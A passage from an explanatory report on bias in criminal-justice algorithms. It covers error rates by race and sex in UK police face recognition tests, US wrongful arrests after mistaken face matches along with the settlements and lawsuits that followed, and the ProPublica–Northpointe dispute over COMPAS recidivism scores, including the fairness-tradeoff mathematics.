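|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Correct person returned** | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 97.4% | 91.9% |
| **False positive identification rate** | | | | | |
| Everyone | 32.6% | 13.1% | 2.7% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| White | 11.6% | 2.4% | 0.04% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
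| Asian | 43.7% | 18.6% | 4.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Black | 51.0% | 23.7% | 5.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| White women | 14.9% | 3.2% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Black women | 71.6% | 38.5% | 9.9% | 1.2% | 0.0% |
| Black men | 26.8% | 6.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At a threshold of 0.80, the software returned a false match in 9.9% of searches for absent Black women and 0.4% of searches for absent Black men. The overall rate of 5.5% for Black people obscures this difference, as combined figures did in Gender Shades. News reports said that the rate for Black women was almost 100 times the rate for white women. That multiple is very imprecise because the figures for white people at this threshold are based on perhaps a single false match. At 0.70, where false matches are common, the rate for Black women is about five times the rate for white women, but the gap is 57 percentage points, compared with 10 at 0.80.

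A threshold of 0.90 eliminated the false matches but created a different disparity. The software then found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the gallery, 91.3% of the white volunteers and 86.9% of the Black volunteers. In a criminal investigation, a missed match helps the person the police are looking for and does not put innocent people under suspicion. But the disparity may mean that fewer crimes by Black offenders are solved, which would harm their victims.

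A false match usually puts at risk someone whose custody photograph is in the database, not the person in the image police submit. The National Physical Laboratory estimated whose faces would come up first in false matches at a threshold of 0.70 if the people police searched for were similar in race and sex to those they arrested. Black women were 1% of the people arrested in the figures it used but would be 9% of the wrongly returned faces, while white men were 69% of those arrested and would be 29% of those faces. The laboratory noted that the choice of whom to search for can affect the mix of people falsely matched more than the software's bias does.

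The test images were much better than most security camera pictures, and the gallery had about one hundredth as many photographs as the real database. If Cognitec's software follows the simple search model, false matches would be far more common in the full database at the same threshold. The gap between groups would also depend on how many people from each group the police have photographed.

### How police forces reversed a stricter threshold

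Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, using internal documents, that the National Police Chiefs' Council then ordered forces to use a higher threshold. This greatly reduced the bias, but the share of searches that returned a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that "a once effective tactic" now produced results "of limited benefit," and the council reversed its decision the following month.

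The police had a real problem, but the drop from 56% to 14% does not show how many useful leads they lost, because it counts correct and false matches together. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 removed only about 8% of the correct matches. Either many of the results the police lost were wrong, or correct matches score much lower with the kinds of pictures police actually use. Someone could have checked by following up a sample of the lost results, but the forces based their complaint on the number of leads.

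The Home Office and the council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey which threshold was in use. But the Home Office said that, at the police's operational setting, the software finds the right person in more than 99% of searches if that person is in the gallery. In the laboratory's results, the software reached that rate only at thresholds of about 0.80 or lower, where the bias is significant. The Home Office said the problem arose "in a limited set of circumstances."

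The Home Office's main defense was human review. A trained operator checks the results of each search, an investigating officer checks any match that the operator confirms, and the police are supposed to find other evidence before they act. The Home Office also said that the police had reissued training and guidance, and that it had bought a new algorithm and asked the police inspectorate to investigate. Human review should catch many mistakes, but the software selects the faces that most resemble the probe, so reviewers judge the hardest cases. The laboratory did not test how well reviewers judge them.

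The council's documents recorded no wrongful arrests from these searches as of November 2025, but nobody knows how many people the police questioned after a false match.

Outside oversight was weak. Ministers knew of the bias in October 2024 and had the final report in April 2025, according to Parallel Parliament's *Police*, a record of parliamentary answers. The Home Office published the report in December 2025. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular meetings with the Home Office and the police. Its deputy commissioner called this "disappointing" in the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). Two elected police and crime commissioners, speaking for their association, the APCC, concluded that police had used the technology "without adequate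 safeguards in place."

### The replacement algorithm

In December 2025 the Home Office expected to begin operational tests of the new algorithm early in 2026. It has also chosen software from the French company Idemia for a new national face matching service. Biometric Update's *UK tucks biometric bias reports deep into police facial recognition plan* reports that the Idemia software found everyone who was in the gallery and made no false matches for any group, over a wide range of thresholds, in the National Physical Laboratory's test.

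This is an excellent result, but a test with a few hundred volunteers and good pictures cannot distinguish a false positive rate of zero from a very small one. Even a very small rate would produce many false matches in a national database.

The change has been slow. In March 2026, the ICO said in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that its talks with the Home Office about the database were still under way, and called on all forces to test routinely for bias. In November 2026, police inspectors found that the algorithm was still more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026). That suggests the police were still using the old software at the time of the inspection.

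The government also plans new legislation. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), published that November, proposes specific legal powers for police use of face recognition and an independent body that could enforce standards.

### A live system: Corsight Apollo 4

Live face recognition scans people as they walk past a camera and alerts officers if someone appears to match a watchlist. As of March 2026, 13 of the 43 police forces in England and Wales used it, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office. A false alert may lead an officer to stop the wrong person.

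The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) covers one such system. The laboratory used video from 2022 in which the same 401 volunteers each walked through crowds in London and Cardiff about ten times. It ran the video against a watchlist of roughly 180,000 faces, much larger than any that police had used, to produce enough false alerts to count.

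At a threshold of 55, which some forces have used, the software recognized volunteers 89% of the time when they were on the watchlist. When they were not, it produced seven false alerts in nearly 4,000 walks. With a watchlist of 18,000, the laboratory would expect about one false alert per 5,700 people. It judged the software equitable at this threshold because the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

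That is weak evidence of equal treatment, because the seven false alerts involved only three people, a Black woman, a Black man and an Asian man, which is far too few to establish a difference or rule one out. A test with fewer volunteers would have been even less likely to detect a difference.

At a threshold of 50, the system gave 21 false alerts, and the difference became significant. The false positive identification rate was 2.67% for Black women, while no white volunteer triggered a false alert. At a threshold of 40, the rate was 10.24% for Black women and 0.24% for white women.

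The laboratory's judgment also depended on the size of the watchlist. Police guidance suggests that false alerts should affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 people. At a threshold of 50 and with a watchlist of 18,000, the expected rate for Black women is about 1 in 375, so the laboratory judged the system inequitable. At the same threshold but with a watchlist of 1,800, the expected rate is about 1 in 3,700, and the laboratory judged the same software equitable. A smaller watchlist makes false alerts rarer for everyone, but it doesn't change how much more often they happen to Black women.

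### Have the best algorithms closed the gap?

The face recognition industry argues that critics are judging it by obsolete products. According to Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software*, Cognitec released version 5.5 in 2020 and has since updated it several times, to version 5.9. The results for Idemia, and for the algorithm that stayed within a factor of three in NIST's test, show that large gaps are avoidable. More accurate algorithms tend to have smaller gaps because they make fewer errors of any kind.

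The industry is right about the best products, but not about the market as a whole. In December 2025, NIST still concluded that leading algorithms generally produce more false positives for women and for African and Asian faces. Improvements also have no effect until customers install them, and the Police National Database was using five-year-old software when the laboratory's report came out.

Even with the best algorithm, police would still face the pressure that led them to reject the stricter threshold. NIST recommends setting the threshold according to the group with the most false positives. This is easy when the probe images are clear, because correct matches score well above the threshold. But the inspectors found officers searching with blurred pictures and pictures of several faces, Bot Mutiny reports. Correct matches score lower when the pictures are poor, so a strict threshold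 discards many of them, which gives police a reason to lower it. In the tests of both Cognitec and Corsight, Black women had by far the most false matches at the lower thresholds.

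## Arrests that followed a mistaken face match

Police in the United States have arrested at least nine people, and by one count more than a dozen, after face matching software returned a photograph of the wrong person. Most known cases involve Black people. In the best-documented cases, investigators treated a resemblance as an identification and skipped ordinary checks that could have cleared the suspect.

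The fullest record comes from Detroit, where police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, in January 2020 for a theft he did not commit. His lawsuit made police reports and sworn testimony public. In its account of the case, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented him, describes it as the first publicly reported case of its kind.

### The search that led to Robert Williams

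In October 2018 a man stole five watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. He stayed for two minutes, wore a baseball cap and never showed the cameras his face clearly, although a salesperson spoke with him for about 25 seconds, according to the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023). Police did nothing for five months. Then a detective requested a face search, and Detroit's analysts forwarded the request to the Michigan State Police.

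Michael King, a face recognition researcher hired by Williams's lawyers, reconstructed the search in *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023). A state examiner, Jennifer Coulson, picked one of three stills and cropped it. Two algorithms, from Rank One Computing and NEC, compared it with about 49 million images, mostly driver's license photos, state IDs and mugshots. Each returned 243 candidates. Coulson testified in *Videotaped deposition of Jennifer Coulson* (2023) that the algorithms always return either 243 candidates or none. The length of the list is therefore not a measure of how good the matches are.

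The search results gave several reasons to doubt the match. An expired license photo of Williams ranked ninth on Rank One's list, but his current license photo, which was also in the database, was not on the list. NEC's list did not include him. A separate search of an FBI system returned nobody.

Coulson then had to compare the candidates with the still by eye, feature by feature. She testified that she usually looks at about 25 candidates if the picture is clear and up to 150 if it is not. An examiner working from a poor picture therefore has more lookalikes to choose from and less detail for ruling them out. Coulson rated this picture "poor" and recorded that features including the hairline, ears, eyebrows and jawline were hidden or not visible. Her supervisor approved the lead four minutes after receiving it.

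### From a lead to an arrest

The report sent to Detroit stated in capital letters that it was not a positive identification and did not give police probable cause, the level of evidence they need for an arrest. It left out the other candidates and Williams's similarity score. Detective Donald Bussa, who took over the case in May 2019, assembled a lineup of six photographs, including Williams's current license photo. He could not get anyone from the store to take part, so he showed it to a security contractor who had only watched the video, and she picked Williams. The ACLU alleged that another detective had already told her about the match, that she looked at a still from the video while choosing, and that Bussa stood nearby.

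Bussa wrote a warrant request the same day. He reported a facial recognition "hit" and the contractor's identification, but allegedly did not disclose that the contractor had never seen the thief in person, that the probe image was poor or that the matching driver's license had expired. A sergeant from the timekeeping office, who had no investigative experience, signed the request. A prosecutor and then a magistrate approved it.

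Police arrested Williams in his driveway in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for about 30 hours. During questioning he held the still next to his face, and the officers realized he was not the man in it. Prosecutors dismissed the charge two weeks after the arrest. Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, later called the investigation "clearly sloppy."

An independent check would have helped most in the four months between the search result and the lineup. Williams was driving home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, his lawyers said, and nobody asked where he had been. Police also had a license plate from other thefts that Bussa thought the same man had committed, and it had no connection to Williams. A supervisor, a sergeant, a prosecutor and a magistrate each approved the next step with no new evidence beyond resemblance.

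### Why the lineup was weak corroboration

If police put a suspect in a lineup because face recognition software found a resemblance, a witness who picks that person out may be noticing the same resemblance. A lineup can be good evidence when police suspect someone for reasons unrelated to appearance, because the witness's choice then adds new information.

A witness's pick is weaker evidence of guilt when witnesses would also often pick an innocent lookalike. Suppose a suspect has a 10% chance of being guilty, and witnesses pick a guilty suspect 60% of the time. If they would pick an innocent suspect only 10% of the time, a pick raises the chance of guilt to 40%. If they would pick an innocent lookalike 50% of the time, a pick raises it only to about 12%.

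The other photographs in the lineup make the problem worse because police choose these "fillers" by hand, so they will usually look less like the culprit than someone software has selected from millions of people. The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) calls such a lineup "rigged." Williams's lineup was weaker still because the contractor had no memory of the thief and was repeating the software's task with footage from the same cameras. She was also white, and people are generally worse at telling apart faces of another race.

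An eyewitness can add evidence to a face match, such as a memory of the culprit's build or voice, but can still mistake a lookalike for the culprit. In February 2023, six Detroit officers arrived at the home of Porcha Woodruff, a 32-year-old Black woman who was eight months pregnant, with a warrant for robbery and carjacking (Cappelletti, 2023, Associated Press). Police had run a face recognition search on gas station video and put an old photo of Woodruff in a lineup, and the carjacking victim picked her. She spent 11 hours in detention, although the video showed that the suspect was not pregnant, according to *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*, a report by the science policy organization Federation of American Scientists.

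Woodruff sued the detective, but in August 2025 Judge Judith Levy ruled for the detective without a trial in *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025). According to Michigan Public (2025), Levy noted that the detective had not immediately known of evidence ruling out Woodruff as an accomplice, and Woodruff's lawyer planned to appeal. The ACLU had predicted in its *Amicus Curiae Brief of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2024) that this would be the first US ruling on a match followed by a lineup to rest on a full record of evidence. Earlier suits had ended in settlements, including one by Michael Oliver. The ACLU of Michigan describes him as a 25-year-old Black man and his case as the second known. Court filings listed in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Oliver v. City of Detroit* show that Oliver also sued Bussa.

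### The rules Detroit accepted

Detroit settled with Williams in June 2024 without admitting liability. The city agreed to new rules and paid him $300,000 (White, 2024, *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*). The rules are attached to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024). The table compares the main rules with what happened to Williams.

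| Step | Williams's case | Rule under the settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Crime | Shoplifting | Police may request a search only for homicide, robbery, sexual assault, aggravated assault or first-degree home invasion |
| Probe image | Rated "poor" | Examiners must reject unsuitable images and disclose any feature that makes the result less reliable |
| Other photos of the suspect | Bussa did not tell the magistrate that the search had missed the current license photo | The paperwork must give the number and dates of other photos of that person in the database |
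| Reason for the lineup | The match | Police need independent, reliable evidence first |
| Witness | A contractor who had watched the video and allegedly knew of the match | The witness must have seen the culprit in person, and police may not mention the search |
| Conduct of the lineup | Bussa was in the room | An officer who does not know which person is the suspect shows the photos one at a time |
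| Reason for the arrest | The match and the lineup | Police need further independent evidence and written approval from two commanders |

The requirement for independent evidence is the most important of these. The settlement also bars lineups that include the photo the software returned, but that rule alone would not have helped Williams, since Bussa used a different photo of him. Part of the limit on types of crime predates the settlement. Detroit stopped allowing searches for nonviolent thefts in September 2019, more than three months before the arrest, but nobody applied the change to the warrant already issued for Williams.

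Warnings and extra sign-offs had already failed to prevent wrongful arrests. In a statement to Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024), the Detroit police said that after Williams's arrest they had adopted a policy requiring three independent sign-offs. A December 2022 version of the policy was in force when they arrested Woodruff two months later. The ACLU of Maryland found that in most of the known wrongful arrests, police had received a standard warning about the limits of a match.

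Detroit also agreed to audit arrests and warrants since 2017 that followed a face search, and to notify prosecutors of any that were based only on a match, or only on a match and a lineup. The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028. As of December 2024, the ACLU knew of no other police department with equally strong protections.

### Lawsuits in 2026

Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent nearly six months in jail after a false face recognition match linked her to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. Police arrested her while she was babysitting four children, and she lost her home because she could not pay her bills from jail. The Federation of American Scientists, which recounts her case without naming her, describes her as white. McConvey (2026) reported in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that she filed a suit in September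 2026 alleging that North Dakota police had treated the match as probable cause without corroborating it. The city of Fargo is a defendant.

Robert Dillon, who lives in southwest Florida, sued several law enforcement agencies with the ACLU's help in June 2026. Police had arrested him on suspicion of trying to lure a child from a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, more than 300 miles from his home. According to ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), the suit alleges that officers ran poor surveillance images through face recognition and received "a 93% match." A similarity score of 93% would not mean a 93% chance that he was guilty. Prosecutors dropped the case within weeks, but Dillon said it took almost a year to clear his record.

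The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office, which runs the system that Florida agencies use, called the claim that it had failed to train officers "patently false." But it agreed that arresting someone solely because of a search result was wrong, and said that any officer who did so was liable. Dillon and the sheriff thus disagree mainly about who was responsible for preventing such an arrest.

The third plaintiff, Alain Vizcay Osorio, won an early ruling in Kentucky. Police in Florence arrested him in 2024 for check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. He alleges that the detective relied solely on a face match, which the department permits only as a lead. The detective has denied wrongdoing.

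In November 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. Meredith ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI," according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). For now, the judge also denied the detective qualified immunity, which protects officials from damages unless they violated a clearly established right.

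At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so Osorio still has to prove them. The ruling does not bind other courts. It also leaves open whether a match and a lineup together would be enough, as in the Detroit case, which Woodruff lost despite the weakness of that combination. New Jersey legislators are considering a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, which could settle the question in that state.

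### How many cases, and who is affected

Published counts of wrongful arrests differ. The Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, counted at least seven confirmed misidentifications by February 2024, six of them of Black people (Sanford, 2024, *Artificial Intelligence Is Putting Innocent People at Risk of Being Incarcerated*). The Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine wrongful arrests by March 2026, mostly of Black people. In June 2026, CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* put the number at more than a dozen.

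Some of the increase reflects new cases, but all of these counts are minimums. The ACLU of Maryland listed six people with pending or settled lawsuits. Lipps, Dillon, Osorio and Christopher Gatlin bring the total to ten. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after a search on a grainy picture of a hooded man.

Some defendants may never learn that a face recognition search led police to them. The ACLU cites a Washington Post investigation that obtained police records from 15 states, covering more than 1,000 criminal investigations that used face recognition. Authorities routinely failed to tell defendants that they had used it.

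Six of the seven people wrongfully arrested in these cases were Black, but comparing error rates by race also requires the number of searches for each group. If police ran 6,000 searches for Black suspects and 1,000 for white suspects, six wrongful arrests in the first group and one in the second would give both groups a rate of one per 1,000 searches. If police ran 3,500 searches for each group, the rate would be six times higher for Black suspects. Nobody has the national figures needed to calculate the actual rates. Detroit's police must report their number of searches every week, but the rules do not require a breakdown by race.

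If police search for Black suspects more often, Black people face more false matches even when the software's false match rate per search is the same for every race. Several of the early cases also came from Detroit, a mostly Black city. NIST found higher false match rates for Black people, which is a good reason to suspect that the software adds to the disparity, but the arrests cannot show by how much.

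Police choices about whom to scan can also create a disparity. Bot Mutiny reports that people from ethnic minorities made up 24% of the people officers selected for face checks in South Wales in 2025, compared with about 7% of the population.

### Rite Aid

The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used face recognition from 2012 to 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting. False matches led employees to confront customers, order some to leave and search an 11-year-old girl. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

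According to the Federation of American Scientists, the FTC found that Rite Aid had put its face recognition system disproportionately in nonwhite neighborhoods, so their residents were more exposed to its mistakes. The FTC also found higher false positive rates in stores that served mainly Black and Asian communities. These findings are stronger evidence of a racial disparity in use than the list of arrests, because they compare errors across many stores. But they describe neighborhoods and do not isolate the software's contribution, since Rite Aid also used poor photos and trained its employees badly.

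### The police case for the technology

Police argue that a face recognition search can produce a lead when they have only a picture of a stranger. Face recognition led to 2,878 arrests by New York's police in the first five years they used it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Police in New Delhi used it to identify almost 3,000 missing children. In 2023, the FBI and a US organization for missing children identified or arrested 68 people suspected of trafficking.

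British ministers make a similar case for live cameras. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) reports that a pilot in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests in six months, including arrests of people wanted for rape and kidnapping. London's Metropolitan Police recorded 10.5% less crime in the area than a year earlier. The force also said the cameras had scanned almost half a million people and produced one false alert, although Statewatch, a civil liberties group, pointed out that the police had not released the full evaluation.

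These numbers are large next to a dozen or so known wrongful arrests, and they matter because some of the people police found were dangerous and some of the children might otherwise have stayed missing. But an arrest total includes any mistaken arrests and does not show how many suspects police would have found anyway. The fall in crime in Croydon might have had other causes. Results from live cameras are also a poor guide to searches like the one that led to Williams, in which police did not know whom they were looking for.

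Police leaders often agree that a face recognition search cannot identify anyone by itself. Craig, the Detroit chief, estimated that the technology would misidentify people 96% of the time if police used nothing else. A rule requiring further evidence before an arrest would not take away the benefits that police claim, because they could still follow up leads from the searches.

### Britain's inspectors and the planned law

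In Britain, the Home Office relies on human review as its main safeguard, but His Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary found in November 2026 that some investigators misunderstood their role in it. The inspectorate examined searches of stored photographs, known as retrospective facial recognition (RFR). Some investigators "didn't know that RFR results were intelligence rather than evidence", Bot Mutiny reports, citing the Guardian. Others made too few inquiries before acting on a possible match. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

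The inspectors warned that this could lead to wrongful arrests. They also found that police had kept custody photographs they should have deleted, so people who should no longer be in the gallery are still at risk of a false match. Ben Russell, who leads on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council, said the police were committed to using the technology responsibly.

The Federation of American Scientists notes that face recognition software is often more accurate than people, so human review adds little if the reviewer only compares the same two pictures. Checking an alibi or phone records is more useful because the result does not depend on what the suspect looks like.

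A week before the inspectors reported, the Home Office announced its plan for a statute. Police would have to follow a legal code of practice and use only technology that had passed independent tests for bias. An independent watchdog could seek an injunction to stop a force from using face recognition if it broke the rules. A separate code would cover businesses, including shops. The government also said the replacement algorithm for searches of stored photographs would be available to police from 2027. The announcement did not include a rule like Detroit's that police must have independent evidence before they arrest someone, although the code could still add one.

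## The COMPAS recidivism score and the dispute over its errors

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime. ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, a 2016 investigation of its use in Broward County, Florida, found that among defendants with no new arrest within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for Black and white defendants. Both findings were accurate. Researchers soon proved that when two groups have different rearrest rates, a tool can almost never be equal by both measures. Both findings also rest on arrest records, which are an unreliable guide to who committed another crime.

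### The questionnaire and the scores

Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections program in Michigan, founded Northpointe in 1989. They sold it to the Canadian conglomerate Constellation Software in 2011, and Northpointe now trades as equivant. COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Besides the standard version, it has versions for young offenders, women and people who have spent a long time in prison, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, an article about another risk tool.

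The standard COMPAS questionnaire has 137 questions. Defendants answer some, and staff fill in others from criminal records. One question is whether a parent was ever in jail or prison, and another is how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. Defendants also say whether they agree with statements such as "A hungry person has a right to steal."

Race is not one of the questions, so two people of different races who give the same answers get the same score. But many of the answers are correlated with race. Brennan told ProPublica that it was difficult to build a score without items such as poverty and joblessness, and that omitting them made the predictions less accurate.

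COMPAS labels scores of 1 to 4 "low," 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high." Each score is a decile, meaning it places a person in one tenth of a ranked comparison group. It is not a probability. In Broward County, each defendant awaiting trial received separate scores for the risk of any new crime, violent crime and failure to appear in court.

Northpointe keeps the COMPAS calculation secret. Shortly before ProPublica published its article, the company told it that the formula included education and employment, but not how much each factor counted. Defense lawyers usually see their client's scores but rarely learn how the software produced them. This became an issue in *State v. Loomis*, a Wisconsin case about the use of COMPAS in sentencing.

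### What ProPublica measured

Broward County used COMPAS mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016) used a public records request to get the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people assessed before trial and matched them by name and date of birth to court records up to April 1, 2016. They checked 400 random cases and found that 3.75% of the matches were wrong.

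ProPublica's reporters counted a defendant as a recidivist if he or she was arrested and jailed for a new offense within two years, the same period Northpointe used. They did not count traffic tickets or arrests for missing a court date. After they removed people with too little follow-up, 7,214 defendants remained.

To calculate error rates, Larson and colleagues had to turn a ten-point score into a yes-or-no prediction. They set the threshold at 5, which grouped medium and high scores as "higher risk." They chose that threshold because, according to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, supervision agencies are more interested in medium and high scores than in low ones.

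| | Black, scored 1–4 | Black, scored 5–10 | White, scored 1–4 | White, scored 5–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest | 990 | 805 | 1,139 | 349 |
| New arrest | 532 | 1,369 | 461 | 505 |

The false positive rate was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488). The false negative rate was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966). COMPAS thus tended to overestimate the risk of Black defendants and to underestimate that of white defendants.

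ProPublica illustrated its analysis of COMPAS scores with pairs of people. Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old with a juvenile record of misdemeanors, received an 8 after she and a friend briefly took a child's bicycle and scooter. Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who had served five years for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery, received a 3 after shoplifting $86 worth of tools. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for a warehouse burglary. The pair shows how badly a score can misjudge individuals, but the error rates are much better evidence, because a journalist could find striking pairs in almost any set of 7,000 predictions.

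Differences in criminal history do not fully explain the gap. After Larson and colleagues adjusted for age, sex, earlier offenses, the seriousness of the current charge and whether the person was arrested again, Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova calculated that, among people with no new arrest, the odds of a higher-risk score were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants, and 1.7 times as high after adjusting for age, sex, earlier offenses and charge. The gap appeared even among people with few or no earlier offenses.

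COMPAS does not use race, so these adjustments cannot show that it treats Black and white defendants with the same answers differently. The remaining gap more likely comes from answers that ProPublica didn't have, such as those about work and education. The gap would still matter to a Black defendant with a clean record who gets a high score because of unemployment.

The score for violent crime was less accurate. Only 20% of the people it rated as higher risk were later arrested for a violent offense. Its false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

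### The replies from Northpointe and from criminologists

Northpointe instead compared the races by positive predictive value, which here is the share of defendants with a higher-risk score who had a new arrest. In ProPublica's table, that share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants, so a higher-risk score was slightly more reliable for Black defendants.

This is the measure a judge needs. Northpointe also objected that ProPublica had not reported overall accuracy by race. Calculated from the table, accuracy was similar for the two groups, at 64% for Black defendants and 67% for white defendants.

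The criminal justice researchers Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* (September 2016) that ProPublica had ignored the accepted way to test an assessment for bias. Under professional standards for educational and psychological tests, a calibrated test is unbiased. A difference between groups' average scores is not itself bias, since the groups may really differ in the outcome.

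They applied this standard to 5,278 Black and white defendants from ProPublica's data. The table shows the share of defendants at each risk level who were arrested again.

| COMPAS level | White defendants | Black defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% |
| High | 73% | 75% |
| All levels | 39% | 52% |

Race added almost nothing to the prediction once the researchers knew a person's score, age and sex. COMPAS also ranked people about equally well within each race. In pairs of white defendants where one was later rearrested and the other was not, it gave the rearrested defendant the higher score about 69% of the time. The figure for Black defendants was about 70%, and guessing would achieve 50%.

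Flores and colleagues also objected to ProPublica's method. They said that Northpointe had designed the recidivism scores for people on probation or parole, not for defendants awaiting trial, and that ProPublica had reduced three risk levels to two. They also criticized ProPublica for treating a result with a p-value of 0.0578 as meaningful, since even trivial differences can reach significance in a sample of more than 10,000.

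The last criticism is fair, but it concerns a side analysis, not the error rates. The first is mainly a criticism of Broward County, which did use these scores on people awaiting trial. On the threshold, Flores and colleagues recalculated the error rates counting only scores of 8 to 10 as high risk. The false positive rates fell to 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants, but the ratio between the two rates grew from about two to about three. ProPublica had reported nearly the same figures, 16% and 5%.

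The United States was considering ways to imprison fewer people, and the researchers thought risk tools could help because statistical predictions are generally more accurate than unaided professional judgment. Their larger worry was that legislators would reject the tools as racist and courts would go back to relying on judgment alone, which might be more biased. That is a reasonable argument for comparing COMPAS with judges, but neither ProPublica nor its critics had made that comparison.

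COMPAS did fail the critics' standard when men and women were compared, though this received much less attention. Larson and colleagues estimated that, of the people rated high risk, 61.2% of men but only 47.5% of women were rearrested within two years. A high rating therefore exaggerated the risk for women. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County did not use it.

### An error in the data

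Everyone in this dispute used data with a mistake in it. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, pointed out that the court records ended around April 1, 2016, so nobody assessed after April 1, 2014 could have two full years of follow-up. ProPublica removed these people if they had no new arrest but kept them if they did. That left 998 extra recidivists in the data.

Matias Barenstein, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission who did the study independently of his job, removed them, which lowered the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%. The table compares the results by race, with error rates calculated from the counts he published.

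| | Black, original | Black, corrected | White, original | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The false positive rate did not change because it depends only on people with no new arrest, and ProPublica had selected those correctly. The false negative rate barely changed because about 38% of the wrongly included recidivists had low scores, compared with 37% of the recidivists who belonged in the data.

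Correcting ProPublica's mistake therefore left its main finding intact and somewhat weakened Northpointe's defense. Among all defendants with a higher-risk score, the share with no new arrest rose from 39% to 48%, so the rating was wrong almost half the time. The difference in predictive value between the races also grew from four percentage points to six. By this measure, which Northpointe preferred, COMPAS was slightly harsher on white defendants, because their higher-risk ratings were more often wrong.

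Neither Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues had noticed the error when they reanalyzed the data. Computer scientists had also used the dataset to test many new methods for making predictions fair. Barenstein could not explain why ProPublica also chose to drop the last 756 people on its list.

### Why both findings could be true

If 100 people each have a 60% chance of a new arrest, a sensible tool gives all of them a high score, and about 40 of them will not be arrested again. Those 40 count as false positives, even though the tool estimated their risk correctly. A group with a larger share of high-risk people has more of these false positives and fewer people without a new arrest. The false positive rate is the first number divided by the second, so it is higher for that group.

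A short derivation makes this exact. Let *p* be the base rate, PPV the positive predictive value, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. In a group of *N* people, *pN* reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who do not reoffend gives

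FPR = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a tool has a positive predictive value of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4 in each of two groups. In the first group, 500 of 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 300 of them, along with 200 of the 500 who do not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 40%. In the second group, 400 of 1,000 people reoffend. The tool flags 240 of them, along with 160 of the 600 who do not, so the false positive rate is about 27%. Because the groups reoffend at different rates, the tool's false positive rates must differ if its positive predictive value and false negative rate are the same in both.

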